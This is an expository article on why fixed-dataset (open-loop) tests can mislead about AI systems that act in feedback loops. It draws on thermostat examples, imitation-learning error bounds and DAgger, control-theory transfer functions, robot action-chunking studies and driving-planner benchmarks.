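# Open-loop evaluation of closed-loop AI systems

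## What it means to test a system in open loop or in closed loop

Open-loop evaluation means scoring a component on inputs that its own outputs cannot change, such as a fixed dataset or a recorded run. Closed-loop evaluation means scoring a system while its outputs affect the inputs it receives next. Machine learning relies heavily on open-loop tests, in which developers hold back part of a dataset, run the finished model on it and count the errors. These tests are easy to run, and anyone who has the data can repeat them. But many of the models tested this way are then used in a loop. A driving model steers the car, which changes the next camera image it receives. A recommender system picks the videos that people see, and its developers later train it on what people watched. A reward model, which learns from human preferences to score a language model's outputs, guides that language model's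 training and so changes the outputs it will have to score next. An AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, issues a command and has to continue from the result. A fixed test measures how well such a component does on the fixed data, and it takes a separate argument or measurement to show that the result carries over to the loop.

The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" come from control engineering. The textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) defines feedback as a situation in which two or more systems that change over time influence each other. The arrangement is a closed loop when the influence runs in a cycle and an open loop when the cycle is broken. The book warns that because each system affects the other, reasoning from cause to effect one part at a time is circular, so engineers have to analyze the whole. Feedback can make a system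 insensitive to variation in its components, but it can also cause oscillation or runaway behavior in a system whose components are well behaved on their own.

AI researchers sometimes use the phrase *closed-loop evaluation* in a different sense. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses it for a testing process whose results feed back into the tests, so that evaluators retire bad metrics and withdraw conclusions. That loop runs through the evaluators, whereas the loop discussed here runs through the system under test.

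### A thermostat and its log

Suppose a thermostat reads the room temperature once a minute and starts or stops the heating. Its *policy*, the rule or model that maps what a system observes to what it does, is to start the heating if the room is at 19 degrees or below, stop it at 21, and otherwise leave it as it is. The heating changes the temperature and the temperature determines the next command, which makes a feedback loop. A *rollout* is one complete run of a policy in a real or simulated environment. In this example, it lasts one day, or 1,440 readings. The *state distribution* of a policy is how often each situation arises when that policy is in control. This thermostat keeps the room between 19 and 21 degrees all day, so a room at 12 degrees has a frequency of zero.

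Suppose that a manufacturer tests a replacement on the log of that day, which records the temperature and whether the heating was running. A command counts as right if it matches the old thermostat's. The replacement stops the heating at 21 degrees, as it should, but never starts it, and otherwise leaves the heating as it is. If the room goes through one cycle of warming and cooling an hour, the log contains 24 readings at which a thermostat must start the heating. The replacement gets those 24 wrong and the other 1,416 right, for a score of 98.3 percent. Once it is installed, the room cools to 19 degrees within the first hour and keeps cooling because the heating stays off. At every later reading the replacement should start the heating but doesn't, so it is wrong for at least 95 percent of the day.

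The log was accurate, and 98.3 percent was a true statement about the log.

### The two scores

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, supply the notation that makes the difference exact. Write π for a policy, s for a state (a situation) and ℓ(s, π) for the loss that the policy incurs in that state. Let $d_\pi^t$ be the distribution of states at step t if π has been in control from the start. The state distribution of the policy over a rollout of T steps is then the average

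$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t .$$

With D for whatever fixed distribution the test data come from, the two scores are

$$L_{\text{open}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\,[\ell(s,\pi)], \qquad L_{\text{closed}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\,[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

The open-loop and closed-loop scores average the same loss, over D and $d_\pi$ respectively. In Ross and colleagues' work on imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's demonstrations, D is the expert's state distribution. The policy's behavior in each situation affects both scores, but in closed loop the policy also determines how often each situation comes up. When the environment's dynamics are unknown and complex, as Ross and colleagues assume, one can only sample $d_\pi$ by running π, not compute it. The closed-loop score therefore requires new rollouts each time the policy changes, while a single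 dataset is enough for the open-loop score of every policy.

If the loss always falls between 0 and 1, the two scores can differ by at most the total variation distance between D and $d_\pi$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of situations. When a component's outputs have no influence on its inputs, D can equal $d_\pi$, in which case the scores are the same. With the faulty thermostat, nearly all of $d_\pi$ falls on temperatures that never occur in the log, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound allows almost any difference. The scores in that example are 0.017 and above 0.95. Between these extremes, the bound is of limited use because calculating the distance requires knowing $d_\pi$.

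The mistake is to infer $L_{\text{closed}}$ directly from $L_{\text{open}}$. People make it about levels ("it errs in 2 percent of cases, so it will err in 2 percent of cases in use") and about rankings ("A beats B on the test set, so A will do better in use"). A ranking can fail just as badly as a level. Suppose a second replacement thermostat starts the heating at 18.5 degrees and stops it at 20.5. On the log, it gives the wrong command whenever the heating is running in a room above 20.5 degrees, and at each moment when the old one started the heating. If the room warms and cools at a steady rate, about one command in seven is wrong, which gives a score of roughly 86 percent. This thermostat would score lower than the one that never starts the heating, even though it would keep the house comfortable all winter.

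Fixed test sets are still valid for many purposes. Some tasks have no loop. For example, a program that reads the addresses on a finished pile of letters gets the same next letter whether or not it misread the last one. Fixed tests also support claims about the dataset itself. In their survey of driving research, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that tests on recorded drives are a good measure of how faithfully a model imitates the recorded driver and allow fast iteration over large amounts of real data. They consider the resulting errors useful diagnostics but insufficient evidence of driving competence. A fixed test can also expose faults in situations that will arise whatever the policy does, such as the first moment of every rollout. For this, the loss must measure real harm and not just difference from a reference, since the second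 thermostat differed from its reference and did no harm.

Finally, an open-loop score may serve as a predictor of closed-loop performance if someone has established how the two are related, either by deriving the loop's behavior from that of its parts or by measuring open-loop and closed-loop scores on many systems and checking whether they correlate. Control theory takes the first approach, and *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) takes the second for driving models.

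### Three systems that change places under feedback

Åström and Murray give two pairs of systems that show how badly a comparison of parts can mislead. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a page of documentation for control software, works the same example through as a set of three:

$$P_1 = \frac{100}{s+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{100}{s-1}.$$

These are transfer functions, which are formulas in a variable s. They describe how much a system amplifies an input oscillating at any given frequency and how far it shifts the oscillation in time.

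When the input of $P_1$ switches from 0 to 1, the output rises smoothly towards 100 over a few seconds. $P_2$ responds almost identically, because it differs only by two lags of 0.025 seconds each, which hardly show in such a slow rise. When both systems receive an oscillation of size 1 at the frequency that separates them most, their outputs differ by 4.84, compared with a steady output of 100 for a constant input of 1. According to JuliaControl, a little measurement noise would make it very hard to tell from the data which model fits better.

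Closing the loop with unit feedback means using the desired value minus the output as the input. $P_1$ then becomes 100/(s + 101), which settles within a few hundredths of a second at 99 percent of the desired value. $P_2$ oscillates more and more widely because of its two short lags. At about six and a half oscillations a second, it returns an oscillation half a cycle late and 1.19 times as large as it went in. Subtracting an oscillation that is half a cycle late amounts to adding it, so the oscillation grows each time it goes around the loop.

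$P_3$ shows the reverse. In open loop it is unstable. Two seconds after the input switches on, the output of $P_1$ has reached 86, while that of $P_3$ has reached 639 and keeps growing without limit. Anyone who compared only these responses would reject $P_3$ as a substitute for $P_1$. Under unit feedback, however, $P_3$ becomes 100/(s + 99), which is nearly the same as the closed-loop formula for $P_1$, and the two respond almost identically.

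Engineers have a measure of similarity that fits these facts. The Vinnicombe metric, or ν-gap, compares two systems at each frequency ω and takes the largest value (the supremum) of

$$\frac{|P_1(i\omega)-P_2(i\omega)|}{\sqrt{(1+|P_1(i\omega)|^2)(1+|P_2(i\omega)|^2)}}.$$

The two systems must satisfy a side condition, and if they don't, the gap is set to 1. The gap lies between 0 and 1, and a small value means that the systems are close for the purposes of feedback. Where both systems amplify strongly, the denominator shrinks the difference between them, because strong feedback would make that difference negligible anyway. The gap therefore mostly reflects how the systems behave where their amplification is near 1, which is where a loop is most at risk of feeding its own oscillations.

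JuliaControl computes a ν-gap of 0.888 between $P_1$ and $P_2$, and of 0.020 between $P_1$ and $P_3$. (Åström and Murray print 0.98 for the first pair, but their formula yields 0.888.) Vinnicombe, who developed the theory of the metric, recommended values below one third for reasonable robustness. Such advice rests on a guarantee that Bernharsson and Åström state as a corollary in the lecture slides *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane*: if a controller stabilizes one system with a stability margin larger than the ν-gap to another system, it also stabilizes the other.

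Whether $P_2$ is a good substitute for $P_1$ depends on the feedback gain. JuliaControl notes that $P_2$ is stable and reasonably well damped at a gain of 0.2, and a short calculation puts the stability limit at about 0.84. The failure at a gain of 1 comes from combining $P_2$ with that much feedback, and doesn't show that $P_2$ is a bad component.

The example is often used to warn against open-loop measurements. *Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) draws roughly that lesson, arguing that the responses of systems by themselves do not show how variation in them will affect a loop. This is right about step responses, the outputs produced by switching on the input. But the ν-gap is also calculated from the parts, and it predicts the loop's behavior very well. An engineer who uses it knows the transfer functions, knows that both systems are linear, and has a measure designed for feedback.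 Someone testing a driving network in city traffic has none of these advantages, and nobody has a transfer function for the other drivers. Open-loop information can therefore help answer closed-loop questions, but the example shows how much one must first know about the rest of the loop.

### Three ways in which a loop invalidates a fixed test

The faulty thermostat failed because it brought about situations that were missing from its test. This is the most direct way for open-loop and closed-loop results to differ. The right answer in each situation stays the same, but the mix of situations changes, and one mistake may lead to a situation where further mistakes are likely. Ross and colleagues bound how fast errors can accumulate this way when a policy imitates an expert.

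Optimization can also make rare errors matter. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in a thousand and scores it above every good answer. On a fixed test of ordinary answers, the model errs 0.1 percent of the time. But if a program generates ten thousand answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the probability that it keeps an overrated one is above 99.99 percent. Researchers call it overoptimization when optimizing a proxy (a measurable score that stands in for the outcome that matters) continues past the point where the true outcome begins to fall. This can happen without a physical environment, because the loop runs from the scorer to whatever people train or select with it, and back.

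People and data can also change in response to the system. A navigation app may correctly predict from last month's records that a side street will be empty at six o'clock. If the app then sends every driver there, the street fills up. The situation may look the same as before (same street, same hour), but the correct answer has changed, so even a test set that covered every possible situation would give misleading results. Researchers call this performative prediction. Recommender systems are a common example because they train on choices they helped to shape.

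All three differ from changes that the system did not cause. A hard winter, a new boiler or tenants who leave the windows open will also alter a thermostat's inputs, but they will do so whichever thermostat is installed. A newer log solves that problem and is fair to every candidate. When the policy itself causes the change, a newer log describes the effects of the policy that was running during the recording, and the next candidate will have different effects. The two kinds of change can be told apart by asking whether the inputs would have been different with another policy in control. Published explanations do not always separate them. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, earlier work attributed the gap between the two scores in driving to compounding errors, to other road users who do not react, and to "distribution shift", a term that commonly covers both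 shifts that the policy causes and shifts that it does not. A driving model in an unfamiliar city faces both kinds, and a better dataset can fix only the problem of unfamiliar streets.

### From the fixed dataset to the live trial

Several tests fall between using a fixed dataset and putting a system into full use, and they differ in how much of the world responds to the system. For the thermostat, the easiest test uses only the log. A better test would compute the room temperature from the new thermostat's own commands, while the residents open and close the windows at the recorded times. This is a form of replay, which means testing a new policy against a recorded run as if the rest of the record would have happened anyway. It would detect a thermostat that never starts the heating, but not one that overheats the room until the residents open every window, because the recorded residents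 do not react. A reactive simulator, whose later states depend on what the tested system does, would include simulated residents who respond to the heat. The most complete test is to install the thermostat in a real house.

Driving research has settled into much the same order, and Guan and colleagues set out what each type of test can support.

| Test | What responds to the driving model | What the test cannot establish alone |
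|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Nothing | Recovery from mistakes, interaction, whether a different path was also safe |
| Non-reactive simulation | The score of the planned path, but no other road user | Reactions of others, recovery after the car has left the recorded path |
| Reactive simulation | The car's surroundings and the simulated traffic | Whether the result holds outside the simulator |
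| Live trial | Real roads and real people | Controlled comparisons that outsiders can repeat |

A test that uses simulation is not always closed loop. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings from real cars, scores a planned path for safety, progress and comfort against traffic that does not react. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* describes it as an approximation to closed-loop testing within an open-loop framework, which seems right. The thermostat replay is a mixed case because the room responds to the thermostat but the residents do not. For any such test, listing what responds to the system and what does not is more informative than arguing over the label.

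Moving up the range also has drawbacks. Closed-loop driving benchmarks are expensive and their results vary from run to run, which is largely why researchers keep looking for open-loop substitutes. Reactive simulators introduce their own errors, since the simulated drivers may not behave like real ones. Even a live trial can leave part of the loop open if it is small. If only a hundred drivers try a navigation app, they won't fill the side street it recommends, so its predictions will look excellent until the whole city uses it. For driving, Guan and colleagues recommend at least one test on real recordings and one in a reactive closed loop, with the scores reported in separate columns.

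## How small errors grow when an imitator acts on its own results

Behavior cloning is the simplest way to train a policy from demonstrations. Developers record the situations an expert encounters while performing a task and the action the expert takes in each, then use supervised learning to train a model that predicts the action from the situation. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) traces the approach to Dean Pomerleau, who in the 1980s drove a vehicle himself and trained a small neural network to turn its camera images into steering angles. The obvious way to test such a model is an open-loop evaluation, which compares its predictions with the expert's actions in recordings held back from training.

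Bagnell describes a smaller version of the problem, in which a model steers a kart in a video game from screenshots. A linear model predicted the human player's steering adequately, and its error was about the same on held-out data as on the training data, so it had not overfitted. The kart still went off the track three or four times a lap, and more demonstrations did not help. Bagnell attributes this to cascading errors. A slightly wrong turn takes the kart toward the edge of the road, where the images look different from most of the training images. The model is more likely to make another mistake there, which takes the kart somewhere even less familiar.

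### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how costly this can become. Suppose that a task lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the expert's states. This ε is the open-loop score. If J(π) is the expected total cost with the imitator in control and J(π\*) is the expert's, then

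$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

To see why, imagine that the expert and the imitator start in the same state and meet the same chance events. As long as the imitator has always chosen the expert's action, the two are in identical states, so the imitator makes its first mistake in a state that the expert also visits. The probability that this happens at step t is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the error rate on the expert's states at that step. After the first mistake the open-loop test offers no information about what the imitator will do. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every step that remains. Adding up the possibilities gives

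$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon .$$

If the error rate is the same at every step, the first sum is about half of T²ε. It can reach the full T²ε when all the mistakes come at the start. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which the imitator's cost is (1 − εT)J(π\*) + T²ε. An imitator would have exactly this cost if, with probability εT, it went wrong at the first step and incurred the maximum cost at every step from then on, and otherwise matched the expert.

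Take ε = 0.01 and T = 100, with no way back after a mistake. The open-loop test leads one to expect one wrong step per run. With the imitator in control, the probability that it is still on course after t steps is 0.99^t, so the expected number of steps off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right) = 100 - 99\left(1-0.99^{100}\right) \approx 37 .$$

More than a third of the runs contain no mistakes. In the others, the imitator is off course for an average of 59 out of 100 steps.

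Mistakes can add up even when they sometimes cancel out. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's formula for a model that predicts a sequence from its own output, where a second error undoes the first. With the same ε and T, the formula gives about 29 wrong predictions in 100.

### What recovery changes

The figure of 37 depends heavily on the assumption that the imitator never recovers from a mistake. The table compares that case with one in which each mistake takes the imitator off course for five steps, including the mistaken one, after which it continues as before. Both cases use an error rate of 0.01.

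| Steps in the run | Wrong steps expected from the open-loop test | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, recovery after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 | 9.5 |
| 400 | 4 | 303 | 19 |

With recovery, time off course grows in proportion to the length of the run. Without it, doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps triples the time off course. (The increase falls short of fourfold because a run has only T steps to lose.)

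Ross and colleagues prove a general version. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the imitator's error rate on the states that it reaches itself. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon .$$

The proof starts with the expert controlling every step and switches the steps to the imitator one at a time, beginning with the first. Each switch adds at most u times the probability that the imitator disagrees with the expert at that step, so all T switches add at most uTε. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the growth is linear. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

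In this theorem, u depends on the task and on how well the expert, rather than the imitator, recovers from an error. ε is now a closed-loop error rate, so developers cannot estimate it from the demonstrations.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) that lowers the error rate on the imitator's own states by collecting training data there. It works as follows:

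1. Record the expert performing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Put the current policy in control and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add these states and answers to the dataset, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the developers keep the policy that performs best in validation. In step 3, the expert's answers go into the dataset but do not steer the kart. The kart keeps drifting towards the edge of the track while the expert indicates how it should turn, so the dataset gradually fills with views from the edge, each paired with the right response. The expert can take control some of the time in early rounds, because the first policies make so many mistakes that they reach states a better policy never would.

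The procedure also provides an estimate of a policy's $L_{\text{closed}}$ if that policy was in sole control during a round. The estimate is the policy's rate of disagreement with the expert's new answers, calculated before retraining.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After five rounds the DAgger policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. Ordinary behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovery. A policy trained with Ross and Bagnell's earlier method, which gradually mixes learned policies into the expert's, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

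In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. So no demonstration showed the character standing right up against one, and the behavior-cloned character often got stuck there. DAgger's character also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert then supplied the right action for those moments, and the character could get free under later policies.

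DAgger helped much less in handwriting recognition, where the only feedback is that the model's guess at one letter becomes an input to its next guess. The model got 83.6 percent of letters right with standard supervised training and 85.5 percent with DAgger. Ross and colleagues note that the model influences only a small part of its input in this task, which would explain why acting on its own results did little harm.

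DAgger has a guarantee that depends on $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on all the states collected over N rounds. If N is roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the trained policies has a cost of at most $J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. The proof requires a "no-regret" learner, meaning one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. Bagnell notes that formal results cover only simpler models, such as linear predictors, although the method often works well with others. The guarantee is also useful only if $\varepsilon_N$ is small. If no available policy can imitate the expert on all the states collected, extra rounds will reveal this but won't fix it.

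This approach requires an expert who can answer questions about states that the learner chose, over many rounds, while imperfect policies are in control. That is easy when the expert is a program and the task is a game, but slow and possibly dangerous with a human expert and a real car.

In the worst case, even unlimited queries to the expert do not help. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier result that, for tasks with S possible states and N demonstrations, every algorithm can lose on the order of ST²/N, even if it may query the expert as DAgger does. In the hard example, the learner has about an S/N chance at each step of being in a state where it has never seen the expert act. A wrong action there is irreversible, so the probability of having failed by step t is about St/N,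 and summing this over the T steps of the run gives the T². To get below this limit, the learner must know how the environment responds to actions, so that it can plan its way back from a mistake. Rajaraman and colleagues show that this knowledge reduces the dependence from T² to T^1.5 and that no algorithm can do better in general.

### The dispute about the horizon

Theorists have reached different conclusions about how much an imitator's error depends on the horizon, the number of steps T. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that behavior cloning can avoid any such dependence if developers train with log loss, which penalizes a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that errors for robots can grow exponentially with the horizon. Both results are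 theorems, so the difference must come from their assumptions.

The 2024 result is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's. They differ partly in their units. If a whole run is scored as one success or failure, a ruined run counts as 1 rather than T, and the argument above bounds the learner's extra failure rate by the probability of making any mistake during the run. The rest of the difference lies in how that probability depends on the data. Suppose the learner chooses from a fixed list of M policies and keeps one that agrees with the expert throughout all N demonstrations. A policy that departs from the expert in a fraction δ of runs passes this check with probability (1 − δ)^N. With high probability, then, any policy that passes has a δ of not much more than ln(M)/N, however long the runs are. Using log loss extends this reasoning to policies that choose actions at random, because the log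 losses of the individual steps add up to the log loss of the whole run.

The argument fails if M, the number of candidate policies, grows with the horizon T. In Rajaraman and colleagues' setting, the expert may follow a different rule at every step, so M grows exponentially with T, and ln(M) grows in proportion to T. With a loss of up to 1 per step, the gap between imitator and expert can again grow with T². But a longer task is not necessarily harder to imitate if the same rule applies throughout and there are enough complete demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the gap did not widen with the horizon in either.

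All of these results require the imitator to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is possible when it chooses among chess moves or words, but generally not when the action is a real number, such as a steering angle. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which a learner fits a smooth function from n exact samples. Its typical error can be as small as 1/n, but if only an exact match counts as right, it is wrong everywhere, so ε = 1 and the T²ε bound is useless. One has to measure how far the imitator's action is from the expert's and then determine whether small distances stay small.

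Small errors can grow large even in systems that look safe. Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody is controlling them and when the expert is. They construct a family of such tasks where a learner can achieve a small error on the expert's data. But any smooth, deterministic imitator will in some cases have a larger error when it controls the system, by a factor proportional to 1.05^T, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The value of 1.05^T is about 131 at 100 steps and more than 17,000 at 200.

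The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that stabilizes it but would destabilize the other. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is facing. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any policy that imitates well therefore risks destabilizing one of the systems, where its small errors grow exponentially. This resembles the transfer functions in the previous section, where a component that worked well in one loop was unstable in another.

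This result holds only under several conditions, and each suggests a way to avoid it. The learner must not know how the system responds to actions. Its policy must be smooth, depend only on the current state, and not use randomness that varies from state to state. The expert's demonstrations must also be narrowly concentrated, because behavior cloning works well if they are spread widely enough around the expert's path. If the system itself is unstable, however, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

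In an experiment on the difficult system, ordinary behavior cloning accumulated large errors. A *diffusion policy*, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and carrying out several actions at a time improved it further. But over the full run, sending no commands did better than every learned policy, because the system settles down when left alone.

### Whether compounding explains what robots do

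*Action chunking* was already standard practice in robotics. A policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot performs several of them before observing again. (Roboticists call this "open-loop execution", where "open-loop" describes how the robot acts rather than how it is tested.) A common explanation for the practice is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer opportunities to compound.

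Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this explanation on four simulated tasks. Their policies took the last two camera frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of these the robot carried out before the policy predicted again from new frames. Policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded most often at an intermediate number, but those trained on an automated expert whose actions depended only on information the policy also had did best when they predicted again after every action. In a furniture assembly task, the researchers then added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the expert's behavior, and the best number became intermediate again.

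A person may hesitate over a table leg for a second before picking it up, but a policy that receives only two frames has no memory of how long it has been hesitating. At each step, continuing to hesitate is a reasonable imitation of the person. Zeng and colleagues saw robots hover over the leg and repeat valid alignment movements until time ran out. This closed-loop failure differs from the kart's because the robot was in familiar states and did what the expert often did there. A step-by-step comparison with the demonstrations could therefore easily have missed the problem.

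To see how much compounding errors contributed, the researchers tried to reduce them in the assembly task. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the memoryless expert did best when it carried out four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding mattered. Going from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations changed the best number of actions only slightly. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, in which a person marks the moment when a failed run needed help, also changed it only slightly, and had no noticeable effect with the history-dependent expert. A longer memory had a larger effect. With 1,000 demonstrations from the history-dependent expert, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2 percent of runs, compared with 90.6 percent for the best two-frame policy, which carried out six. On two tasks with real robots, extending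 the memory from two frames to eight reduced the best number of actions from eight to two, although each setting had only 20 trials.

This is good evidence that compounding errors are not the whole explanation, but weaker evidence about how much they matter in general, because the direct comparison covers only one task. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found that long action sequences helped on a tool-hanging task even with a memoryless expert. Zeng and colleagues hypothesize that the cause was scarce training data or an expert that succeeded only about 70 percent of the time.

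In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) directly measured how errors grow. At many points in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal added to one action a random error about as large as a trained policy's typical error, then compared the disturbed run with an undisturbed one. In one condition, the robot carried out the remaining planned or recorded actions without using new observations. In the other, the policy received a new observation and replanned after every step, with the same random draws in both runs so that they differed only in the added error. Goyal classed a state as stable if the fitted rate implied that the gap between the runs at least halved over the measurement period, and as unstable if it implied that the gap at least doubled, provided that the direction of change was statistically clear.

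Without replanning, between 0 and 5.5 percent of the states in the demonstrations were stable over 24 steps, depending on the task, between 3 and 31 percent were unstable, and the rest showed no clear change. Replanning often stopped errors from clearly growing but rarely made them clearly shrink. Only 3 to 88 states per task were stable, while hundreds were not. Observing more often therefore does not guarantee recovery. Goyal notes that training on demonstrations alone gives a policy little information about what to do after a deviation.

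The growth was also brief. In a lifting task, 69.7 percent of states were unstable over 8 steps but only 21.1 percent over 24, because the gap opened quickly and then leveled off. This is far from the sustained exponential growth in Simchowitz and colleagues' worst case. But Goyal measured distances rather than task failures, and a gap that has stopped growing may already be wide enough to make a robot miss a hole with a peg.

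### An open-loop measure that pointed the wrong way

A policy can look robust on recorded states because it relies on something that stops being reliable once the policy is in control. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, found an example in simulated robot arms that pick up a can or fit a nut onto a peg. Each policy learned from 200 human demonstrations. Malili added random noise to the object's recorded position, as developers often do to make policies less sensitive to perception errors.

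The open-loop measurement used states from the demonstrations. Malili shifted the object's reported position by 5 millimeters in each direction, measured how much the policy's action changed, and divided that by the change in the action of a policy trained without noise. This ratio, α, is 1 if the policy relies on the reported position as much as the one trained without noise, and 0 if it ignores the position. For diffusion policies trained with 12 millimeters of noise on the can task, α was about 0.25, so a 10-millimeter error in the reported position should move the arm's target by only 2.5 millimeters.

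The policies could afford to discount the reading because they had another clue. The human demonstrators steered towards the object, so the position of the arm itself indicated where the object was. Malili calls this clue a proprioceptive anchor (proprioception is a body's sense of its own position). The policies acted as if they weighted the reading by

$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V+s^2},$$

where s² is the variance of the noise in the reading and V is the variance of the error in the clue from the arm. Malili estimated V at one noise level, and the formula then predicted ten values of α at other noise levels with an average error of 0.025.

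Once the policy controls the arm, a reading that is consistently 10 millimeters off sends the arm towards the wrong place, and the arm's position then seems to confirm the reading. Fifteen of the noise-trained policies passed the competence and measurement checks that Malili had set in advance. When in control, all 15 were more sensitive to a constant error than α had indicated, and eight followed the error fully.

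The noise training also made the diffusion policies worse at the task. With perfect readings, policies trained without noise succeeded on the can task 100 percent of the time, while those trained with 6, 12 and 24 millimeters of noise succeeded 88, 65 and 22 percent of the time. The diffusion policy with the lowest α looked the most robust in open loop but was the most fragile in closed loop. For a simpler kind of neural network, α was only weakly related to success.

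Nevertheless, α predicted success well. Malili plotted success against α for the can policies already tested in rollouts, trained new diffusion policies at 9 and 18 millimeters of noise, and measured their α on recorded states. Before running them, Malili predicted success rates of 76.0 and 40.2 percent. The actual rates were 75.8 and 37.5 percent, over 120 runs each. The open-loop measurement became informative once rollouts of similar policies had established how it related to success, and that relationship was the opposite of the intuitive one. However, the result rests on only one task, one type of policy and synthetic noise. The amount of training noise alone predicts success equally well, so α may not be the cause of the failures.

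### What a closed-loop test of an imitator needs

A closed-loop test has to put the imitator in control for complete rollouts and score whether it accomplished the task. Agreement with the expert is the wrong measure because a policy may succeed by acting differently from the expert, or fail while agreeing, as the hovering robots did. Twenty rollouts are too few to separate most competing policies, since a policy that succeeds in 10 of them has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 30 to 70 percent. With 120 rollouts and the same success rate, the interval is about 9 percentage points on either side.

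A good imitator seldom leaves the expert's path in a short test from an ordinary starting position. Some rollouts should therefore begin where the demonstrations never went but the expert could still recover, such as with the kart at the edge of the track or the game character pressed against an obstacle. Malili's results suggest including constant as well as random errors in what the policy perceives, because chunked policies averaged out much of the fast random noise but could not average out a constant offset.

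Recovery also needs to be measured separately, because a success rate combines how often a policy errs with how well it recovers, and the two affect longer tasks differently. Goyal's paired runs are one way to measure recovery, as long as the results state how many steps they cover. Suppose that one imitator errs once in 1,000 steps and never recovers, while another errs once in 100 steps and is always back on course after five. In an open-loop test, the first would have a tenth of the second's error rate. In rollouts of 100 steps, they would perform about equally, with averages of 4.9 and 4.7 steps off course. Over 400 steps, the first would average 71 steps off course and the second 19.

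## Driving benchmarks: trajectory error against actual driving

The planner of a self-driving car takes in the car's surroundings, its route and its own motion, and produces a path for the next few seconds. Many research groups have archives of human driving, so the cheapest test is to give the planner a recorded moment and compare its path with the one the human went on to drive. If $\hat y_t$ is the planned position at time t and $y_t$ is the human's, the average displacement error over T time steps is

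$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t - y_t\rVert ,$$

in meters. Papers often call this the L2 error.

In closed loop, a controller converts the start of the planned path into steering, throttle and braking, a simulator moves the car, and the planner produces a new path from wherever the car ends up. The score depends on whether the car hit anything, left the road or ran a red light, and on how far it got.

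### Why the two scores disagree

In a recording, every frame shows the car where the human drove it, however bad the planner's plan is. A planner that aims slightly too far right in every frame never has to deal with the resulting drift, which took the kart off the track in the previous section. The other road users don't respond to the plan either. If the planner would have pulled out in front of a van, the recording doesn't show whether the van would have braked.

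Displacement error also penalizes valid alternatives. Suppose a fallen branch lies in the middle of a road, and half of all drivers pass it 1.5 meters to the left and half 1.5 meters to the right. A planner that always passes on the left matches half the drivers exactly and is 3 meters away from the rest, for an average error of 1.5 meters. A planner that drives straight into the branch is 1.5 meters away from every driver, so its average error is the same and its mean squared error is half as large.

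Finally, a planner can use the car's own speed to predict the recorded path. If the human driver has seen a red light and begun to brake, the planner can continue the slowdown and produce a nearly correct path even if it has not detected the light. When the planner is in control, no human has begun braking, so it has to detect the light itself.

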